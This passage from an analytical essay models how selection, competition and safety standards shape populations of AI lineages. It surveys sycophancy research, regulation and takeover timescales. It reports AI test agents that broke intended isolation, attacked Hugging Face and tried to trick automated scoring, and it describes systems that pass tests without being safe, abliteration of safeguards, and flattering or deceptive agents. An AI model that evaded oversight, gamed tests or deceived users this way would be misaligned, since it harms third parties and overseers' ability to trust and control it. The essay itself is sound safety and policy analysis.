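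Now suppose an AI at 0.7 replaces the one at 0.2. Every weighted average now peaks between 0.7 and 0.9, so the condition fails. The smallest possible ε is 0.2, so the theorem guarantees only that the company will lose no more than 0.4, but it would lose only 0.25 even with the worst choice on the scale. The company may still get good advice, but both advisers now favour giving AI more control than the company wants. A regulator who counted providers would see no change, because there are still two.

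The protection can also disappear suddenly. Even an unpopular AI keeps the condition satisfied as long as it is available and its provider keeps competing. If the AI at 0.2 starts with half the market and its rival grows 10% faster per generation, its share falls below 1% after 49 generations. If its maker then retires it, the guarantee ends.

Selection may make AIs less benevolent towards humans. Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation* describes Brendan Kelters's argument that this will tend to happen as AIs gain influence over the environment they share with us. Competition can also directly reduce variety in what AIs produce. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites work by Raghavan in which competing AI models tend to produce similar content, although stronger competition can counteract this.

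In the King's College London proposal, selection can act through persuasion. Suppose 10% of agents are harmful and each agent meets one other at random per round. Harmful agents convert 6% of the helpful ones they meet, while helpful agents convert 4% of the harmful ones. Harmful agents would then make up half the population after about 110 rounds. If every agent were ten times as easy to influence, this would take 12 rounds. Making agents easier to influence therefore speeds up the spread of whichever side is more persuasive, and the debates did not establish whether that would be the helpful or the harmful agents.

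### Whether competition rewards serving users well

Defenders of competition can reply that selection may improve the AIs. In the example above, the company might have dropped the AI at 0.2 because the one at 0.7 was closer to its ideal. A new AI at 0.6 would then beat the one at 0.7, and this could continue until some AI reached 0.5. The company would no longer need the convex hull, because competition would have produced an aligned adviser. A Fortune article about Anthropic makes the commercial version of this argument under the heading "Safety leads to sales".

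The best evidence for the reply comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or forecasting share prices, with or without a chatbot's advice. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings on average, and became more accurate on tasks with correct answers. Users found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no clear trend towards sycophancy among 54 other models from eight companies.

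Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as they like, so the fact that these users did not want more flattery does not mean they wanted less. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), users rated sycophantic models as better and more trustworthy despite the harms named in the title. They called a sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" about as often as a non-sycophantic one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study in which AIs approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. According to research cited in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), training can strengthen this tendency because human raters reward answers that match their beliefs.

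The difference may depend on whether users can check the advice. Suppose that an honest AI is right 90% of the time and a flattering one 80%. Users give a point for each answer that they check and find correct. For each answer they don't check, they give the flattering AI 0.05 points more than the honest one because it is pleasant. The honest AI scores higher only if users check more than a third of the answers. Competition should therefore reward good service more reliably in programming or forecasting, where mistakes eventually become visible, than in advice about a quarrel. Similarly, a bidding agent can win a contract over a better competitor by making false claims.

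Better judgement by users does not help when other people bear the harm. The convex hull theorem protects the user's interests, whatever they are. If the company in the example wants to give its agents a control level of 0.5 but the public would be safe only at 0.1, perfect competition among advisers will result in 0.5. Similarly, if a sales agent profits by breaking the law unnoticed, an owner who measures results carefully will choose it sooner than a careless owner would.

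## Minimum safety standards that remove the most dangerous lineages

Competition among advisers protects the people who use them, but does little for others whom AI agents might harm. A safety floor, which bars anyone from training, releasing or copying a system that falls below a minimum standard, could protect both groups. Lineages above the floor can still differ in architecture, training data, developer and purpose. The aim is to reduce variation in power-seeking while keeping the variety that hedges against shared flaws. Unlike the central control over AI reproduction that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want, a floor lets developers and customers decide which of the permitted systems spread.

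### What a floor does to selection

Suppose a regulator bars any system with a power-seeking score above 0.5. In the earlier three-lineage example, this removes the aggressive lineage, which scores 0.9. The constrained and moderate lineages now make up two thirds and one third of the population, and mean power-seeking drops at once from 0.24 to 0.167. Mean fitness is 1.033 and the average of fitness times score is 0.1767, so the covariance is 0.1767 − 0.1667 × 1.0333, or 0.0044. Selection now raises mean power-seeking by 0.004 per generation instead of 0.032.

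The floor also keeps the selection term at or below 0.005, so retraining that lowers every score by 0.005 per generation is enough to offset it. Without a floor, the term grew to 0.057 by the fourth generation and overtook the developers' retraining.

A minimum safety standard that reduces the number of lineages from three to two leaves a weaker hedge. The table assumes that each lineage has an independent 10% chance of a dangerous flaw.

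| Highest score allowed | Lineages left | Selection term | Chance that every lineage is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3 | 0.032 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.004 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.5, and the aggressive lineage's developer retrains it to 0.3 | 3 | 0.005 | 0.1% |

The last row shows the best outcome. It assumes that retraining also lowers the lineage's fitness to 1.1, the same as the moderate lineage's. If its fitness stays at 1.5, perhaps because customers came for the low price, the selection term is 0.009. A floor should therefore give developers a way to bring a lineage back into compliance.

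These figures leave out new variants. A new lineage scoring 0.49 would be legal, and probably fitter than the moderate one if power-seeking still helped systems spread. Over time, the population's scores would rise to just below the limit. A regulator should therefore set the limit at a level that would be tolerable if every system reached it.

Voluntary improvement by the safest developers cannot replace minimum standards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has long relied on what he calls a "race to the top", though he now wants legislation too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that other companies adopt a responsible practice once they start losing recruits over it. That could lower power-seeking scores in every lineage, although the evidence is his own account of Anthropic's hiring. But if only the constrained lineage improves, from 0.1 to zero,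 mean power-seeking falls to 0.18 while the selection term rises from 0.032 to 0.037, because the lineages now differ more. The aggressive lineage's developer may also be the least likely to join such a race.

### Leaks and weak enforcement

Inspectors will miss some aggressive systems, but they can still prevent the aggressive lineage from taking over. That lineage has a fitness of 1.5, compared with 1.1 for the moderate lineage and 1.0 for the constrained one. If inspectors remove a quarter of its systems in each generation, its fitness falls to 1.125 and it still takes over. If they remove more than a third, it shrinks relative to both of the others.

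However, inspection has to continue, because a single purge that missed one in 100 aggressive systems would let the lineage return to a tenth of the population in 13 generations.

Approval before release is also not enough if systems change while they run. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. They want developers to digitally sign each variant of an agent so that it can be revoked later, run agents in isolated environments, and keep independent logs of high-risk actions. Cloud companies could then refuse to run unsigned agents.

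None of this would affect a model that someone has downloaded to a private computer. Users can remove its safeguards, for instance through "abliteration", which alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. Nobody can recall the copies, so the last reliable chance to enforce a minimum standard is before the developer publishes the weights. Testers would need to try removing the safeguards themselves and judge the model by how it behaves afterward.

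### Systems that pass tests without being safe

Systems that survive a purge may have inherited a trait that makes them behave well in tests, like the skilful deceivers described earlier. Later purges would then miss their successors too, and the lineage would grow at its full rate while compliance looked almost perfect.

A regulator can detect this by holding back some tests and never using their results to reject or retrain individual systems. If systems that pass the official test do much worse on the hidden ones, the official test has begun to select for good test results rather than safety, and the regulator should replace it. Incident reports from ordinary use provide another check, but only after some harm has occurred.

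Limits could also depend on something other than behaviour, such as pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal of this kind by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each company would promise not to cross a common limit on pretraining loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a given milestone.

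Loss is a poor basis for removing power-seeking lineages because it tracks general ability, and two models with the same loss could differ greatly in power-seeking. It also does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which Højmark and colleagues found that o3 became more reward-seeking. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit based on it would need other measures to offset its drawbacks.

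### Relocation

A developer can avoid a national rule by moving abroad, much as banks avoided capital rules by shifting assets into separate companies. If the developer of the aggressive lineage moves and keeps all its customers, average power-seeking worldwide rises just as it would have without the minimum standard.

Rules on using a system are harder to escape than rules on building one. If countries with four fifths of the world's computing power refuse to run the aggressive lineage, it can run on at most the remaining fifth, wherever its developer is based. That would limit its growth but not prevent all of its harm, since agents in one country can break into computers in another.

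Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that domestic rules are not enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

This objection is weaker against a minimum standard than against a general slowdown. A country that barred a few lineages and let the rest advance might lose little of its lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, led open-weight models even after Moonshot removed some of its hacking skill. But if power-seeking systems are also the most capable, excluding them would give up much of that lead, and a country that did so alone would be under pressure to stop.

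### A blind spot common to every lineage

A minimum standard can also make the remaining lineages more alike. Suppose two lineages each have a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, and a test misses 10% of such flaws. In the table, "same" means the lineages have, or the tests miss, exactly the same flaws.

| Safety training | Tests | Chance that both lineages have a flaw that gets through |
|---|---|---|
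| Different | None | 1% |
| Different | Different | 0.01% |
| Different | Same | 0.1% |
| Same | Same | 1% |

If a regulator required both developers to use the same training method and test, the risk of joint failure would be as high as with no testing. Each lineage would still be ten times safer on its own, but neither could catch the other's flaws.

The remedy is to specify the result a system must achieve, leave the method open, and have several organisations design the tests independently. But if developers can choose their testers, lenient testers would win the most business, and selection would lower the standard. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the testers and requiring a system to pass every test, though this would mistakenly reject more systems that are safe.

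### What current rules and proposals exclude

Most existing rules require developers to disclose risks but do not bar dangerous models. Laws in California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Each large developer writes its own framework, so the most careless one can set itself the lowest standard. The report defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

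The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a minimum standard. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can ask providers to restrict or recall a model, and can fine providers that refuse. But the Act does not define a level of power-seeking that would trigger a recall, so recalls would depend largely on the Commission's judgment.

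The table compares these laws with two recent initiatives. It takes New York's thresholds from Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) and its fines from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

| Rule or proposal | What it excludes | Whom it covers | Enforcement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
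| EU AI Act | Models that the Commission has a provider restrict or recall | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties generally above 10²⁵ training operations | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Under the Act's 2024 timetable, duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | No models directly | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
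| New York's RAISE Act | No models directly | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Amodei's plan | Training runs and releases that a government agency blocks | Developers of the most advanced models | Outside tests, and evaluators inside companies | Proposal only |
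| Paris Call | No models | Companies and governments that signed | None | Signed on 9 November 2026 |

New York's law mentions a behaviour close to power-seeking. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so customers may never learn which lineages to avoid.

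The penalties are also small. The maximum fine for a repeat violation is less than 0.6% of the annual revenue of any developer above the $500 million threshold. If an aggressive lineage grows 50% per generation while others grow 10% or less, such a fine would hardly reduce its fitness, although bad publicity might.

New York is still building the capacity to enforce its law. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

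Amodei's plan of 30 November comes closest to setting a real minimum standard. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that a government agency could stop a company from training or releasing a model that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. The standard would become stricter as models became more capable. Companies would also have to assess models that they use only internally, which a rule that applied only at release would not require. Evaluators with the same access as employees would check whether safety practices work as companies describe them, which is a stronger defence against test-passing than outside tests alone.

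One part of the plan would slow selection without excluding anything. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which Häggström (2026) considers far too short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If a generation of models takes 90 days to develop and depends entirely on the newest model's help, a 14-day wait reduces the number of generations per year from 4.1 to 3.5, and a 90-day wait halves it. The real effect would be smaller because developers could keep using older models during the wait. Selection within each generation would be as strong as before.

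Congress has not acted on any of this. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that there were "no new laws, no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject. The leading companies had signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, but it was voluntary.

The Paris Call is also voluntary. Its text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training, and to outside evaluation "where appropriate". It sets no common risk limits. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so developers still have many places to work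 outside the commitments.

The signatories also plan common evaluation tools and a public collection of testing protocols and benchmarks. These would make results easier to compare and help countries that cannot design their own tests. But shared tests could miss the same dangers in every lineage, and developers could train their models on the published ones. The red lines campaign's proposal is much closer to an international minimum standard. It calls for governments to agree on clear limits and robust enforcement by the end of 2026.

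### Whether floors favour large companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen report that he argues big developers can spread the fixed costs of compliance over a single family of models, but that these costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses now use. If compliance cost $5 million a year, for example, it would take 1% of a company's revenue if it earned $500 million, but half if it earned $10 million.

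*Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson 2026) suggests that the leading companies may sincerely want to slow down, but that doing so would also suit them strategically. This is a reason to examine the details of their proposals, though it does not show that minimum standards would fail to remove dangerous lineages.

The usual reply to Sacks is to exempt small companies, and California and New York do exempt them from many duties. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that startups dispute whether a $500 million revenue threshold spares them the burden. Exemptions also leave a gap, because a small company can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model and a revenue threshold would not cover it. A better compromise might be to require the expensive tests of the original model's developer and only a cheap check of whether a modified version is still within the limit. That would fit most of the custom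 models Sacks describes, which descend from a few originals.

The loss of diversity is harder to dismiss. In the earlier model in which constrained systems police aggressive ones, the risk of a takeover was 0.1% with ten providers and 1.4% with four. If the expense of a floor drove out six of ten providers, the floor would have to cut each remaining provider's chance of turning aggressive from 5% to about 1.3% just to bring the risk back to 0.1%. A floor with strict limits would therefore be safer if it were inexpensive to comply with, perhaps through publicly funded testing.

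## The cases compared: when selection outpaces the benefit of diversity

A safety floor weakens selection but also removes some diversity. How good that trade is depends on the timescale, because diversity protects against shared flaws as soon as an organisation runs a second lineage, whereas selection may need dozens of generations to make a rare aggressive lineage common.

### How long a takeover takes

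Suppose an aggressive lineage makes up a share x of the population and grows by a factor of 1 + s relative to the rest in each generation. The ratio of aggressive systems to others, x/(1 − x), then grows by the same factor. The natural logarithm of that ratio, called the logit of x, therefore rises by ln(1 + s) every generation. Dividing the total rise by the rise per generation gives the number of generations needed to grow from share a to share b:

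t = [logit(b) − logit(a)] / ln(1 + s)

The logit of 1% is −4.6 and the logit of 50% is 0. A 10% advantage adds 0.095 to the logit per generation, so growing from 1% to 50% takes 48 generations. A 50% advantage adds 0.405, so the same growth takes 11 generations. The table converts these generations into calendar time.

| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 50% | If a generation lasts four months | If it lasts 60 days | If it lasts a day |
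|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 232 | 77 years | 38 years | 8 months |
| 10% | 48 | 16 years | 8 years | 7 weeks |
| 50% | 11 | 3.8 years | 1.9 years | 11 days |

The starting share matters less than the advantage. With a 10% advantage, a lineage that starts at 0.1% instead of 1% needs 24 more generations. Cutting the advantage from 10% to 2% adds 184 generations.

The formula leaves out luck, which can wipe out a lineage while it has only a few systems, and assumes that s is constant. Under these assumptions, the lineage's share follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Laufer and colleagues found S-curves in the growth of the ten largest model families on Hugging Face, but they counted the models in each family, not its share of all models. Such a count also flattens when developers move on to a newer base model, so the curves are not evidence of a constant advantage.

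### How long a generation lasts

Four months is now a long time between versions of a leading model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 57 and 60 days apart. These dates come from *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, which puts Anthropic's average interval between models of any kind at 46 days in the first half of the year and 26 days after that. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra as one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

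Counting all companies' releases as one series would make generations look shorter than they are. By 新智元's count, Anthropic, OpenAI and ten Chinese companies together released a new flagship model about every six days, but most of these models were not successors of one another. They gave selection more variants to act on but did not shorten any lineage's generations.

Customers also switch models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, uses data from the cloud company Vercel to report that AI models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. But this speeds up selection only if customers also change lineages, and a customer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 stays within the same one.

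Shorter generations also help an aggressive lineage take over sooner only if its advantage per generation doesn't shrink proportionally. If a developer releases models twice as often but each release brings half the advantage, the lineage takes over in about the same number of years.

Real market shares can move much faster than a 10% advantage would allow. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), open-weight models handled 11% of tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June on the company's gateway, which passes requests from companies' applications to AI models. In the formula, that growth corresponds to an advantage of about 80% a month, enough to go from 1% to half of the market in eight months.

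The advantage was far from constant, though. DeepSeek, one of the open-weight developers, released two V4 models in May and went from under 1% of tokens in April to 17% that month, according to Host Hunters' *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume*. Its share relative to everyone else's grew at least twentyfold. Another month at that rate would have given it about 80% of all tokens, but in June it had 22.6%. Putting one month's growth into the takeover formula can therefore give a badly wrong forecast for the next month.

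Price probably explains most of the shift. In June, open-weight models accounted for 29% of tokens but under 4% of spending, so they cost at most about a tenth as much per token as the others. Price differences that large would hide a 10% advantage from power-seeking. If income from customers pays for the next generation of models, spending is a better measure of fitness than tokens, and open-weight models still accounted for little of it.

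### When the growing risk cancels the hedge

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a world relying on a single lineage has a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, which accounts for the chance that the lineage is aggressive. Suppose also that a diverse population has a yearly risk of 1% plus 10% times the aggressive share of the population. If that share starts at 1%, the diverse population's risk starts at 1.1%, a little over half that of the single lineage.

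The two risks are equal when the aggressive share reaches 10%, which takes about 25 generations with s = 0.1. After that, the diverse population is more dangerous in any given year. But because it was safer in the earlier years, its total risk since the start equals the single lineage's only after about 41 generations.

| Advantage per generation | Yearly risk passes 2% (four-month generations) | Total risk catches up (four-month) | Yearly risk passes 2% (60-day generations) | Total risk catches up (60-day) |
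|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 years | 65 years | 20 years | 32 years |
| 10% | 8 years | 14 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 2 years | 3 years | 1 year | 1.6 years |

The better choice therefore depends on how far ahead people look. With a 10% advantage and four-month generations, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 14% for the diverse population and 18% for the single lineage. Within 20 years, it is about 51% for the diverse population and 33% for the single lineage.

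The crossover also depends on how much harm the aggressive lineage does. In general, it comes at the share

x* = (risk of the single lineage − basic risk of the diverse population) / extra risk from a fully aggressive population

Here x* is (2% − 1%)/10%, or 10%. If a fully aggressive population added 5 percentage points of risk instead of 10, the crossover would come at a share of 20%, after 34 generations. If it added less than one point, the diverse population would always be safer. The diverse population would also remain safer if punishment by constrained systems, fights among the aggressive ones, a minimum safety standard, or something else kept the aggressive share below x*.

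The calculation assumes that nobody reacts as the aggressive share grows. Developers and governments would have many chances to notice and respond over eight years, but they might have none over eight weeks. This is one reason to worry more about prompts and self-copying agents than about yearly model releases.

### Harm that arrives before selection can act

Some catastrophes would happen too quickly for selection to matter. With four-month generations and a 10% advantage, the aggressive share grows from 1% to only 1.3% in the first year. If the main danger is that a newly released model does something disastrous within weeks, the outcome depends almost entirely on what flaws the systems had at the start and how many systems shared them.

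An incident in July 2026 showed how quickly harmful behaviour can spread without selection. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it.

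The agents' main message board began on the evening of 8 July. Early on 11 July one agent reported a breakthrough against Hugging Face, and by that afternoon participation in the attack among agents on the board had risen from about 20% to over 90%. Selection with a 10% advantage would have needed 38 generations to produce that change. This change involved no generations, since OpenAI had launched the agents and joining the attack did not cause an agent to be copied. The agents read one another's messages and changed what they were doing.

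The incident is better evidence for diversity than against it. About 95% of the attackers ran on one research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Among the agents in METR's data that had used the board, 1,074 ran on the research model and 122 on Sol. These figures suggest that roughly 60% of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 30% of Sol's. The estimates come from rounded numbers, and the two groups may have differed in when they ran or how long they had left. But even if the estimates are right, 30% is a high rate for a second model that a diverse population would rely on to behave differently from the first.

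Similarity may also have made it easier for the agents to cooperate. They often understood messages that seemed too brief to make sense. METR thinks this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents built on unrelated models might have found it harder to work together, which would be a benefit of diversity beyond the hedge against shared flaws.

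### The cases side by side

The table compares the July attack with the experiments, the downloadable models, the chatbot personas and the mortgage lenders.

| Case | What varied | How it passed on | Length of a generation | Who chose the survivors | Did harm raise fitness? | What stopped or limited the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token market (Pilgrim and colleagues) | Prompts | Claude rewrote a parent's prompt | About 10 rounds to replace 20 agents | A bankruptcy rule set by researchers | Yes, because short wrong answers were cheaper | The experiment ended |
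| Game tournaments | Models and strategies | Copying rules set by researchers | One round of simulated copying | Payoffs, through the researchers' rules | Yes in large anonymous groups and short matches, mostly not in long matches between pairs | Retaliation by other players |
| Self-spreading texts in the laboratory | Texts in agents' files | Agents saved and reworded them | Ten turns of conversation | The agents that received them | Usually not | A short warning, and models that ignored the texts |
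| Downloadable models | Weights, licences and safeguards | Copying and fine-tuning | Irregular | Developers and users | No sign of it in downloads | No takeover occurred |
| Spiral Personas | Tone, requests and projects | Users copied seeds, and GPT-4o produced similar personas by itself | Perhaps two months or less | Users | Unknown | Changes to ChatGPT slowed it |
| Mortgage lenders before 2008 | Lending rules | Company routines and imitation | About a year | Investors and borrowers | Probably, until house prices fell | Losses and the withdrawal of funding |
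| July 2026 attack | Little, since most agents ran on one model | Messages between agents | None | Nobody | It had no effect on copying | The agents' runs ended and Hugging Face cut off access |

### Conditions that recur

In every case where harmful behaviour clearly raised fitness, whoever chose the survivors either ignored the harm or could not trace it. The token market had no penalty for wrong answers. In large anonymous groups, players could not tell who had defected. Subprime lenders could pass losses to investors who had not seen how little the lenders checked. The two markets that Pilgrim and colleagues set up make the cleanest comparison, because both began with the same model and the same kind of prompts. Fining errors raised accuracy and charging for text lowered it, so the amount of variation at the start did not determine which way the population went.

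A trait also has to survive copying. Suppose that a fraction m of successors lose it in each generation. While the trait is rare, it spreads only if

(1 + s)(1 − m) > 1

On Hugging Face, 15% of fine-tuned models have a different licence from their parent, and Laufer and colleagues found that 23% are for a different task. If power-seeking disappeared as often as licences change, a 10% advantage would not be enough for it to spread, because 1.1 × 0.85 is 0.935, which is less than 1. With a 20% advantage, it would spread but level off at a share of [(1 + s)(1 − m) − 1]/s, or 10%. The diverse population in the illustration becomes as risky as the single lineage at exactly that share. Nobody has measured how often power-seeking survives fine-tuning, so the true value of m could be much higher or lower than 15%.

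Imperfect copying can also make a population more aggressive. Laufer and colleagues found an ordering of the 20 most common licences, running mostly from restrictive to permissive, that accounts for 84% of the licence changes they saw. If built-in constraints wore away in one direction in the same way, aggression would spread even without competition. If 1% of constrained systems lost their constraints in each generation and never regained them, the aggressive share would grow from 1% to 10% in ten generations with no fitness advantage. Selection with a 10% fitness advantage would take 25 generations to produce the same growth. Constraints could also erode among the modified copies of a single model, so reducing the number of lineages would not prevent this.

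Most of the cases outside the laboratory lasted for only a few generations. In the timeline in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, users typically met a Spiral Persona in April 2025 and began writing and testing new seeds in June. If a generation typically took two months, the surge between April and August spanned about two generations. Even a variant with a 50% advantage would have grown from 1% to only 2.2%. The timing varied, and some users probably shared seeds much sooner, but selection still had little time to shape the personas. This strengthens the case that they resembled one another mainly because GPT-4o produced most of them.

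Countrywide had more time. Its lending grew about 25% a year faster than other lenders' between 2000 and 2005. At that pace, its share of new American mortgages would have risen from 16% in 2005 to half in about 2012. The housing market collapsed first, and Countrywide had a new owner by the end of 2008. Many lenders had become riskier, so disaster struck without any one of them taking over the market.

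Growth figures for the winners also tend to overstate their advantage, because the winners are picked out after they have grown. In the token market, the largest lineage went from 5% to an average of 93% of the population in 25 rounds, which the formula converts into an advantage of about 25% a round. The same calculation gives 9% a round for the neutral condition, where one lineage still ended up largest even though none had any advantage. Countrywide also stands out because it grew, so its 25% probably overstates whatever advantage its lending rules gave it.

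### Conditions that differ

The cases differ in how much evidence they provide about diversity itself. In Dell'Ariccia and colleagues' mortgage data, subprime lenders refused fewer applicants where more lenders competed, but having more lenders does not necessarily mean having more varied lending rules. None of the AI cases in the table compared populations with more and fewer lineages under the same incentives.

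They also differ in what carried the behaviour, and therefore in what could remove it. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, when it replaced the software the agents used to communicate. New agents had set up another by the afternoon of 8 July, and according to METR, the agent that started the main board that evening did not know about it. The tendency to set up boards apparently came from the models and their tasks, so deleting the text did not remove it. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the research model and restricted access to it, which is a form of breeder selection against that lineage. METR did not investigate whether the model might have influenced later ones, for instance by generating their training data.

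With the Spiral Personas, the text mattered more, because users could still paste existing seeds into other models after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025. In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez wrote that the number of cases still seemed to be rising, though more slowly than before August. Another commenter pointed to earlier personas with similar elements and expected those elements to recombine in a new form if developers removed Spiralism.

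In three of the cases outside the laboratory, somebody controlled a resource that the spread depended on. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its computers on 13 July, OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o, and investors could stop funding mortgage lenders. Hugging Face cut off access two days after the attack intensified, but investors kept funding risky lending for years because it still looked profitable. With downloadable models, nobody can withdraw a copy that is already on someone else's computer. If a harmful version started to outgrow the others, people could refuse to host or run it, but they would have to do so in many places at once.
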